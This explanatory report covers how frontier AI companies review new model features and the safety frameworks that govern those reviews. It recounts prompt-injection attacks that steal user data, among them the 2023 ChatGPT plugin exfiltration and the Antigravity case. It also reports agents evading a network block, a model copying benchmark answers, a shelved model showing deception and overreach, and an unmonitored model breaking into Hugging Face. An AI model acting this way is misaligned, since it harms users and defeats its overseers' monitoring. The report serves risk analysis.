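# How frontier AI companies decide to release new model features, and whether those releases cross safety lines

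## What is a feature decision, and what counts as a safety line?

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models and sell access to them through products such as chatbots and coding assistants. A company can make a product more powerful by training a better model, or by keeping the same model and changing what it can do, access or remember. For example, it might let the model operate a web browser or connect it to a user's email. This second kind of change is a feature, even if it involves some extra training. A feature decision is the company's choice of whether to release a feature, when, to whom and with what safeguards.

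Critics say that companies release risky abilities this way before anyone has evaluated them properly, and that everyone then gets used to them. The companies answer that they learn what the risks are by releasing systems in steps, a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what a feature changes and which lines a release might cross.

### The model and the product around it

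A model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The company can then use the same weights, unchanged, in as many products as it likes.

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. The core of a harness is a loop, which *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes step by step. The harness gives the model the current state of the task, checks the reply for a request to use a tool, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, then repeats these steps until the task looks complete. Other parts of the harness choose what goes into the model's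 limited input, store information between sessions, and block certain actions until a person approves them. A system that works this way and acts in the world with limited human oversight is called an agent.

The same model, with identical weights, can be used in three different products. The first is a plain chatbot. When a user asks about flights to Lisbon, it answers from its training data, which may be years out of date, and the worst that can happen is that the user believes something false or harmful. The second product adds a browser. The model requests the airline's page, the harness fetches it, and the answer is current. If the harness also allows clicking and typing, the model can buy the ticket. The third product adds access to the user's email and a memory. The model can then find the travel dates in a message from the user's sister, reply to her under the user's name, and six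 months later choose an aisle seat because the user once mentioned a bad knee.

The harness also affects how well a model works. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test on 50 mobile-software tasks in which the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% (one task) in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% (six tasks) in the code editor Cursor's harness. With so few successes, the sixfold ratio deserves little weight.

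The boundary is less clear than the Lisbon example suggests. Companies increasingly train frontier models using a particular harness, and models tend to gain abilities that once needed extra software, so releasing some features also means releasing new weights.

### Five kinds of feature

| Kind | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for acting | The model can operate software as well as write text | A web browser; running code; computer use, in which a model works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard as a person would |
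| Access to private data | The model can read material that is not public | Email, calendars, company files |
| Persistence | Information or activity outlasts one conversation | Memory; always-on agents, which keep working, and may start tasks themselves, while the user is away |
| Form and content | The product takes in or puts out a new sort of material | Voice, images, sexual content |
| Developer access | Outside programmers can alter the model's behaviour | Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples |

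Unlike the other kinds of feature, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, using examples the customer supplies. The kinds also overlap. Anthropic's computer use belongs in the first row, but it also lets the model see any private data on the user's screen. Always-on agents such as OpenAI's dots are of little use without tools.

### The ChatGPT plugins of March 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins for its chatbot, ChatGPT, an early example of giving tools to a released model. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, that a language model could only "emit text" out of the box. Plugins let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use services from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier.

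OpenAI openly warned that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions and might make fraudsters more capable. It had also done red-teaming, in which people or models act as attackers to find failures. The red-teamers, some from outside the company, found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, misuse the information they received, and carry out prompt injection.

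Prompt injection is an attack in which text the model reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the model wrongly obeys. It works because the user's request and a stranger's web page both reach the model as text. The attack was public by 1 March 2023, when the software developer and blogger Willison (2023) drew attention to a demonstration against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could see the pages a user had open. Instructions planted in one of those pages made the chatbot trick the user into revealing personal information.

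OpenAI shipped plugins with restrictions. Its own browsing plugin could fetch pages but could not submit forms. Code ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without internet access. OpenAI first gave access to a small group from a waiting list. Some of the outside experts who had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, were still uneasy. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, told the Financial Times (2023) that the system was "frozen" and had no memory, and asked what would happen if it had access to the internet. OpenAI replied that it had tested plugins before launch.

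About two months after the launch, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that took private data through ChatGPT plugins. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration of this kind he had seen. ChatGPT used a plugin called WebPilot to open a web page with hidden instructions. Following them, it used the Zapier plugin to fetch the user's latest email, summarised it, attached the summary to a web address, and opened that address with WebPilot. Whoever ran the site could then read the summary in the request. OpenAI's ban on submitting forms covered its own browsing plugin and not WebPilot, but it would have done little to prevent this anyway, because a request to read a page can carry data out. OpenAI had conceded in its announcement that the restriction reduced risk without eliminating it.

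Rehberger's attack was a demonstration with no real victim. OpenAI has since retired plugins, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt-injection attacks succeeded less often as training against them improved during 2025. The case still matters because OpenAI had named the risk and added partial safeguards, yet an outsider got past them within weeks.

### From internal use to general availability

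The usual path to release begins inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a process that starts with research in sandboxes and moves to internal deployment, when the company tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. External deployment follows, with safeguards against misuse, and then incident response. Companies often split external deployment into a research preview, which goes to a limited set of users under an experimental label, and general availability, which opens the feature to all intended customers.

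*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have become more open about external releases, but little is known about how they decide on internal ones, even though the most advanced systems often go to staff first. Some researchers suspect that internal deployment has hardly any governance.

Several groups take part in the decision. Product teams build the feature and usually want to release it. Safety teams test it, lawyers check that it complies with the law, and senior executives decide whether it ships. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure for the most serious risks. Staff write a report on whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, a second report on the safeguards and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews the reports and recommends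 whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

Outside testers work at the company's invitation. OpenAI commits to having them test for dangerous capabilities when it judges that a deployment needs deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". The GPT-4 red-teamers who spoke to the Financial Times each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour.

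A system card is a company's published report on the safety testing of a model or product. Companies sometimes publish similar findings for features. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists Operator, an agent that works a web browser, and deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, alongside new models as launches for which the company had published safety findings. Practice varies across the industry, though, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that most organisations do not work systematically through the ways people might misuse a system.

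A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it measures and what it must do when they appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares such documents and finds that they share commitments on when to run tests, when to halt development and how to hold the company to its own rules.

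### Four kinds of safety line

Someone who complains that a release crossed a safety line may mean any of four kinds of line. In each case somebody has stated the line, so the complaint can be checked.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The aim is to decide on those safeguards before a launch is near. UK government guidance recommended that companies set these thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each, and be prepared to pause if the protections are not ready. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown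 flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Reaching a threshold does not itself break the framework's rules, but releasing the model without the required safeguards does.

These thresholds are very high. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It deliberately set the bar there to focus attention on the worst risks. A feature that exposed a million private inboxes would probably fall far short of it. Ziosi and colleagues show another weakness by comparing capability thresholds with aviation rules. American regulators limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, which sets a limit on how likely the harm can be. A capability threshold instead measures what a model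 can do and uses that as a proxy for risk. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

A promised safeguard is more concrete. It is a protection the company has said a feature will have, like the sandbox without internet access in 2023. Anyone who finds the protection missing doesn't need to estimate a risk to say the company broke its promise.

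Laws and company policies can draw the safety line in different places. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, that document sets the threshold for systemic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, far below the threshold for severe harm in the company's own framework.

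Last, a published launch standard is a bar that a company says a product must meet before release, even if no threshold or law prevents the release. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 debut of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back, which concern the model's conduct more than its power. Such a standard binds a company only as far as the company has spelled it out. If outsiders learn where the bar was only when a model fails to meet it, they can't tell whether earlier models met it.

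A release can cross none of these lines and still harm many people. Suppose a company adds email to its chatbot. The model is well below every capability threshold, the legal paperwork is in order, and the assistant asks before it sends anything, as the company promised. The published launch standard allows at most 1% of prompt-injection attacks to succeed in testing, and the feature passes with exactly 1%. Criminals then send a message containing a prompt injection to two million users. If the attack works as often as it did in testing, 20,000 people approve a harmless-looking reply that contains their bank details, and many of them lose money.

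Suppose instead that there are no criminals, but a faulty update switches off the confirmation step for a weekend. The assistant sends several thousand replies without asking, all of which the users wanted. The company has clearly broken its promise, though nobody is worse off. How it responds matters more than the lapse. It can repair the step and find out why no alarm went off, or it can notice that users liked the faster service and question whether the step was ever needed.

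## How can a new feature make an unchanged model more dangerous?

Even when the weights stay the same, a feature may make a model more useful to someone who means harm. It may also put ordinary users at risk by letting strangers reach the model and by letting its mistakes affect more people for longer.

### From advice to action

If a chatbot can only explain how to break into a server, a person still has to understand the answer, type the commands and fix whatever goes wrong. With access to a command line, the same model can do all of that itself, so the person needs much less skill.

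OpenAI accounts for added tools in its Preparedness Framework. One definition of the Critical level for cyberattacks describes a "tool-augmented model", and one for biology describes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, can make a biological threat without human help. Under both definitions, OpenAI has to judge the model and its tools together.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a harmless version of the laboratory case that researchers had built by 2023. The researchers connected copies of GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a liquid-handling robot. Given a request as short as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the system looked up a procedure, wrote code for the robot and caught failures in that code.

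Tools also let a model carry out actions nobody asked for, which without tools it could only suggest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents on 642 programming tasks and blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model. When agents couldn't download software they needed, some forged a substitute. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a download request as permitted traffic, but the block still stopped it.

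### Compute-equivalent gain

Search and code execution also make a model better at tasks it could already attempt. Davidson and colleagues measured how much better. Because a ten-point gain on a maths test isn't equivalent to a ten-point gain on a coding test, they converted every improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then adds a browser, which raises the model's score on a test. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the browser. A gain of 5 means that, on this test, the browser helped as much as training with five times the compute.

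One example in the survey is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. For WebGPT, which learned to answer questions with a browser, the gain was above 13 and the fine-tuning took about 0.01% of the original training compute. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Some techniques, though, multiplied the compute needed for each answer by 100 or more.

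These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warned that the papers they relied on may have used tests that favored the methods being studied. The measure also fails for some of the features that matter most here. If no model can buy a plane ticket without a browser, no amount of extra training can match the effect of adding one, so the ratio is meaningless.

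### The same model in different harnesses

Most newer studies report the scores directly. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 61.7% in a third harness, the Latch agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain for the same model on a coding test, from 45.9% in a standard harness to 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when all were tested in the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among top models.

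Dan and colleagues found almost the opposite. They ran three models with downloadable weights in three harnesses each. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Two models' success rates differed by less than two points between harnesses, while the third, Inkling, differed by 7.5. The harness had more effect on token use (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

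Part of the explanation is that these models were already solving most of the tasks, which left little room for a better harness to help. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, shows the same narrowing on another coding test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The harness effect also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank under different harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on a web-browsing one, although the second estimate is very uncertain. A company that sees little harness effect in coding shouldn't assume the same for a browser feature.

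Giving a model access to something new is also different from swapping one set of file-editing tools for another. Before they cut off network access, Dan and colleagues had found a frontier model copying solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. Such copying is cheating on a benchmark, but a model with search could use the same ability to help someone with a dangerous task whose solution is online.

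Direct measurements on dangerous tasks are rarer. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 30 hazardous protein-design problems and scored the answers against existing laboratory data, so no proteins had to be made. On its risk scale, zero is the average variant that laboratories had measured. The models scored 0.359 in a single attempt without tools, and 0.475 with biological design tools and up to four rounds of revision. The share of designs in the most dangerous tenth rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%. It is unclear how much of these increases came from the tools rather than the extra rounds, because the runs with extra rounds but no tools were too noisy to use for comparison.

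A harness can affect a model's compliance with rules as well as its capabilities. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests compliance with banking conduct rules. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewer and 82.1% in one where it had to search for the policy. Another model showed no significant difference. A good safety result from a chat window may therefore not carry over to a product that works differently.

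### More time to work

An always-on agent can use far more tokens on a problem than a chatbot that replies within a minute, so persistence can raise capability too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this for hacking tasks using a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

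Outside hacking, the results vary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised token budgets well above the usual levels and let models submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose by about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and by about as much on FrontierMath, though only 12 problems were used. The gain was 0.3 points on a medical test and on SWE-Bench Pro, the coding test that Dan and colleagues later revised. The usual coding budget was already up to 16 million tokens, so there may have been little left to gain. A model that keeps running out of tokens won't necessarily do better with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet doubling the limit barely helped.

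Extra attempts are most useful when the model can tell whether it has succeeded. In hacking it usually can, because an intruder can see whether they got in. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could do with this signal and only eight hours on one high-end chip. They improved an agent's score on a set of high-school hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score, without help from a stronger model. Some of their methods retrained the model, but others only changed its instructions or let it try again.

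Long runs also give mistakes time to build up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Real agents do better than this when they notice and fix their errors, and Zhang and colleagues argue that whether they can depends heavily on the harness. They describe two ways the harness can fail. One is context drift, in which information about the original task, such as an instruction from the first hour never to contact customers, gradually drops out of what the model sees. The other is a long control lag, which is the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving the correction. If a file fails to load and the model learns of it ten steps later, it has taken those ten steps as if the file had loaded.

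Letting a model think longer can make it more vulnerable to manipulation. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tests agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as those that push shoppers into unwanted purchases. Raising the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 256 to 16,384 tokens increased the manipulation's success rate from 38.5% to 71.2%.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the combination that made the 2023 plugin attack possible. An agent is open to data theft when it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send the private data out.

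Removing any one of the three abilities stops this kind of theft. If an assistant can read the user's files and send messages but never sees a stranger's text, the attacker has no way to instruct it. If it can read files and strangers' text but can't send anything, the attacker can mislead the user but receives no data. If it can read strangers' text and send messages but has no access to private data, the attacker can't use it to steal any.

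Features that are safe individually can therefore be unsafe together. Suppose a company has an assistant that reads email but can't send anything out. Email already supplies two of the three ingredients, because the inbox is private and anyone can write to it. The company then lets the assistant display images from the web. This adds the third ingredient, because loading an image sends a request to a web address, and that request can carry the user's data out, as it did in the plugin attack. A reviewer who looks at image display alone sees only a cosmetic change.

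The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Users add more combinations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to models, and no vendor can test them all. A single tool can also provide a dangerous combination, as in Willison's example of a GitHub connector that could read public messages from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

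Google's code editor Antigravity had a similar weakness in 2025. As Willison reports, the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type in an online programming guide. Gemini read the guide, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser agent to send them to a malicious site.

Vendors have promptly fixed most of the cases that Willison collected, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. He doubts that filters are an adequate defense, since products that claim to catch 95% of attacks still let one in twenty through. Blocking the route protects against data theft, but an agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage without sending any data out.

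### Repeated exposure

A low failure rate in testing can still mean a high chance of failure in use. If an attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attacks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds of another, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. An always-on agent that receives ten malicious emails a week would reach 500 in less than a year. If a filter stops 95% of attacks, an attacker who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

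The formula also shows that many attacks can succeed after release even if none succeeded in testing. Suppose a company tries 1,000 attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the test can't confidently rule out rates below 0.3%. At that rate, a million attacks on real users would produce about 3,000 successes.

Attempts are often not independent, which sometimes helps the user. If the model handles a message the same way each time, a criminal who sends it 500 times may fail every time. Risk can also vary between users. If half of them have settings that block the attack completely and the other half face a success rate of 0.4%, the average is still 0.2%, but about 43% of users suffer at least one successful attack in 500 attempts, compared with 63% if everyone faced the 0.2% rate. Some targets also block repeated attempts.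 Wei and colleagues point out that a login page may lock an account after several wrong guesses.

At other times the formula underestimates the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure will have better odds on the next try. Memory can also let one successful attack affect many conversations, because a malicious instruction saved from a web page may return in later ones.

Wide release raises the expected number of failures, whether or not the failures are independent. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it about 99% of the time, but a product that handles 50 million tasks a day would produce about 500 failures daily. If the failures share a cause, such as one phrase that fools the model every time, they may come in clusters, and the company may see none for months and then thousands in an afternoon.

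### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

It's much harder for a test to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can, because somebody may later find a better harness. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and the best harnesses available at the time. Even so, its framework describes a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

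How well an earlier test covers a later feature depends largely on what the test included. If testers gave the model a browser and a command line in March, a browser feature in June may add little they haven't already measured, and the company can reasonably rely on the old result. If the June feature lets the model work for a week with 20 times the tokens, the March score could be far too low. The company's framework determines whether it must then test again. A capability test also measures little of the risk from the lethal trifecta, which depends on what the product connects the model to.

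*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects to giving a lower bound because the purpose of testing is to put an upper bound on what a model can do. The objection is reasonable, because a company needs to know that a model is below the threshold before releasing it without extra safeguards, and a lower bound can't establish that.

Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protections starting at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. They cited Anthropic's 2023 rules, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also calls for safety margins, and says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI did this with Astra. In August 2026, it wrote in *Responding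 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and a month later it announced that the model had reached the Critical level. A buffer is a guess about what future features will add. Harness effects range from under two points to more than 20, so it's hard to see how one margin could suit every feature.

Current users may also get much less out of a model than a test does. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems with possible harmful uses. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Yet the models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners didn't know how to use them well. A feature that plans the work and writes the prompts for the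 user could close that gap, even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

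## When do company safety frameworks require a new review?

A company's own rules largely determine whether it must test a model again before adding a feature. OpenAI's rules mention new features but require a review only if a feature undermines earlier findings. Anthropic's rules tie reviews to models and the calendar, with no separate trigger for features. Both companies limit these rules to catastrophic harm, which leaves out most of what could go wrong with a memory feature or a chatbot companion.

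### What brings a feature under OpenAI's rules

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release externally, an agent that goes well beyond earlier ones (even if only staff use it), and a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

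OpenAI counts fine-tuning, releasing the weights and "significant new features" as significant changes in how it deploys an existing model. Such a change needs a new review only if it makes the existing capabilities report or safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable".

This can happen even if the feature adds nothing to the model's abilities. In an appendix, OpenAI lists arguments that a safeguards report can use to show that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, won't cause severe harm. One argument is that the model lacks the access or persistence it would need. The safeguards that support this argument include limits on internet access, other tools, login credentials and stored state. A browser, an email connector and a memory feature each loosen one of those limits. Another argument relies on a person approving the agent's actions, so a looser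 confirmation policy (the rules on when an agent must ask first) would weaken it.

If the old report used such an argument, the feature should prompt a new review. If the report relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests, its reasoning might still hold with the feature added. Outsiders often can't tell which case applies, because OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes.

The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but the framework doesn't specify who must refer them, and a product team that considers its change cosmetic has little reason to do so. Employees can report a suspected violation, but only if they notice it. OpenAI also sets no numerical threshold, such as a given rise in test scores or in the token budget, for when a feature counts as "significant".

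### From a capabilities report to a launch decision

Suppose OpenAI wants to extend the time an existing model can work at a command line from an hour to a week. An earlier capabilities report, based on runs lasting a few hours, put the model below the High level for cyberattacks. The Safety Advisory Group decides that this report no longer applies.

Staff begin with automated tests that OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the group in a new capabilities report. The group can then conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming or an outside assessment. The preset scores inform the group's decision but don't bind it, so the group can correct for a bad test or explain away an unwelcome result.

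If the model reaches High in the week-long runs, OpenAI can't release the feature until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a safeguards report that lists the ways the feature could lead to such harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work and the risk that remains. For misuse by criminals, the evidence might show that the model resists attempts to get around its refusals, that monitors catch offenders in time, or that only vetted customers have access.

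OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse earlier safeguards with little new stress-testing. That seems reasonable for a slightly better chatbot but is riskier for an agent that runs for a week, because a monitor built for short conversations may miss an attack spread over thousands of harmless-looking steps.

A finding of Critical would require OpenAI to have safeguards during development as well as at launch. Under the framework, OpenAI would also have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

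After receiving both reports, the group can recommend release, request more evidence or propose different conditions, such as a smaller set of users. It must try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require approval from either before a launch.

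For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability results and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is above High, it also promises to publish information about safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release a feature without any public record if it doesn't consider the release a major deployment.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for its more sensible structure and for covering misaligned models used inside the company. It also objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Although the procedure is fairly specific, two careful reviewers could agree that a monitor catches 90% of attacks and still disagree about whether that is enough.

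### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Version 2 still appears to be in use, although OpenAI has announced a replacement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and that another unreleased model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that it had mostly drafted in 2023.

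The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in any rule that triggers safeguards based on a model's estimated capability: if the estimate is too low, the safeguards can stay off. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

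OpenAI had already changed some of its practices. Constantin describes monitoring that checks a model's internal activity at every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also applied it whenever Astra uses tools. Because this second rule depends partly on what the model can access, it suits features better than a rule based on test scores alone.

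In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI's announcement of this on 1 September still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, kept the same three areas of dangerous capability and the High and Critical levels.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the process. OpenAI says the team remains.

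### Harms that fall outside the framework

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars for economic damage, excludes most failures of consumer features. A leak of a million people's private conversations would have to cost each of them $100,000 to cause even $100 billion in damage.

The size of the harm is one of several tests. OpenAI fully tracks a type of capability only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the capability. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This last condition rules out many harms that build up slowly. If a companion feature left 100,000 users badly isolated after two years, the total harm would be large, but OpenAI could argue that it had time to notice and change the product.

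Most harms from memory, companionship or loss of privacy therefore don't trigger a review under OpenAI's framework. A memory feature could still trigger one for another reason. For example, an agent that keeps notes for weeks may be better at hacking, and OpenAI would then have to reassess the agent's cyber capabilities. The framework wouldn't require that review to cover who else might read the notes.

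Version 1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion and set a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society.

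The blogger replied that a need for action by society doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. The post also reports that OpenAI's o3 model recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. That would have been a modest step, since OpenAI studies research categories without setting High and Critical thresholds for them. OpenAI's argument works better for ordinary persuasion than for persuasion at the old Critical threshold, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could plausibly cause harm on the scale the framework is meant to prevent.

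Other OpenAI policies address some of these risks. OpenAI cites its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It also investigates influence operations and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. Its privacy policy governs personal data, and its Frontier Governance Framework has a risk tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI may review a companion or memory feature under other internal rules, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't require a review before launch.

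### The marginal-risk clause

Competition can also lower the safeguards the framework requires. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and three conditions then apply:

- OpenAI must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
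- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

An example illustrates the case for the clause. Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that can help a beginner make a known pathogen. OpenAI has a similar model behind filters that also block thousands of legitimate biologists. A terrorist can now use the rival's model instead, so OpenAI's filters prevent less harm than before but still hinder the biologists just as much.

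But the filters may still do some good, since OpenAI's model might be easier to use, or a court might order the rival to withdraw its model a month later. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any filter counts as "more protective". The main constraint is then OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk won't rise. The public acknowledgement at least gives outsiders a chance to challenge that judgement.

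A rival's conduct can also affect an ordinary review, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already present from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't need the clause for features outside the tracked areas. If a rival launched an AI companion without age checks, the Preparedness Framework wouldn't stop OpenAI from doing the same.

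### Anthropic's older triggers

Anthropic began with firmer rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set required protections, called AI Safety Levels, for different levels of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

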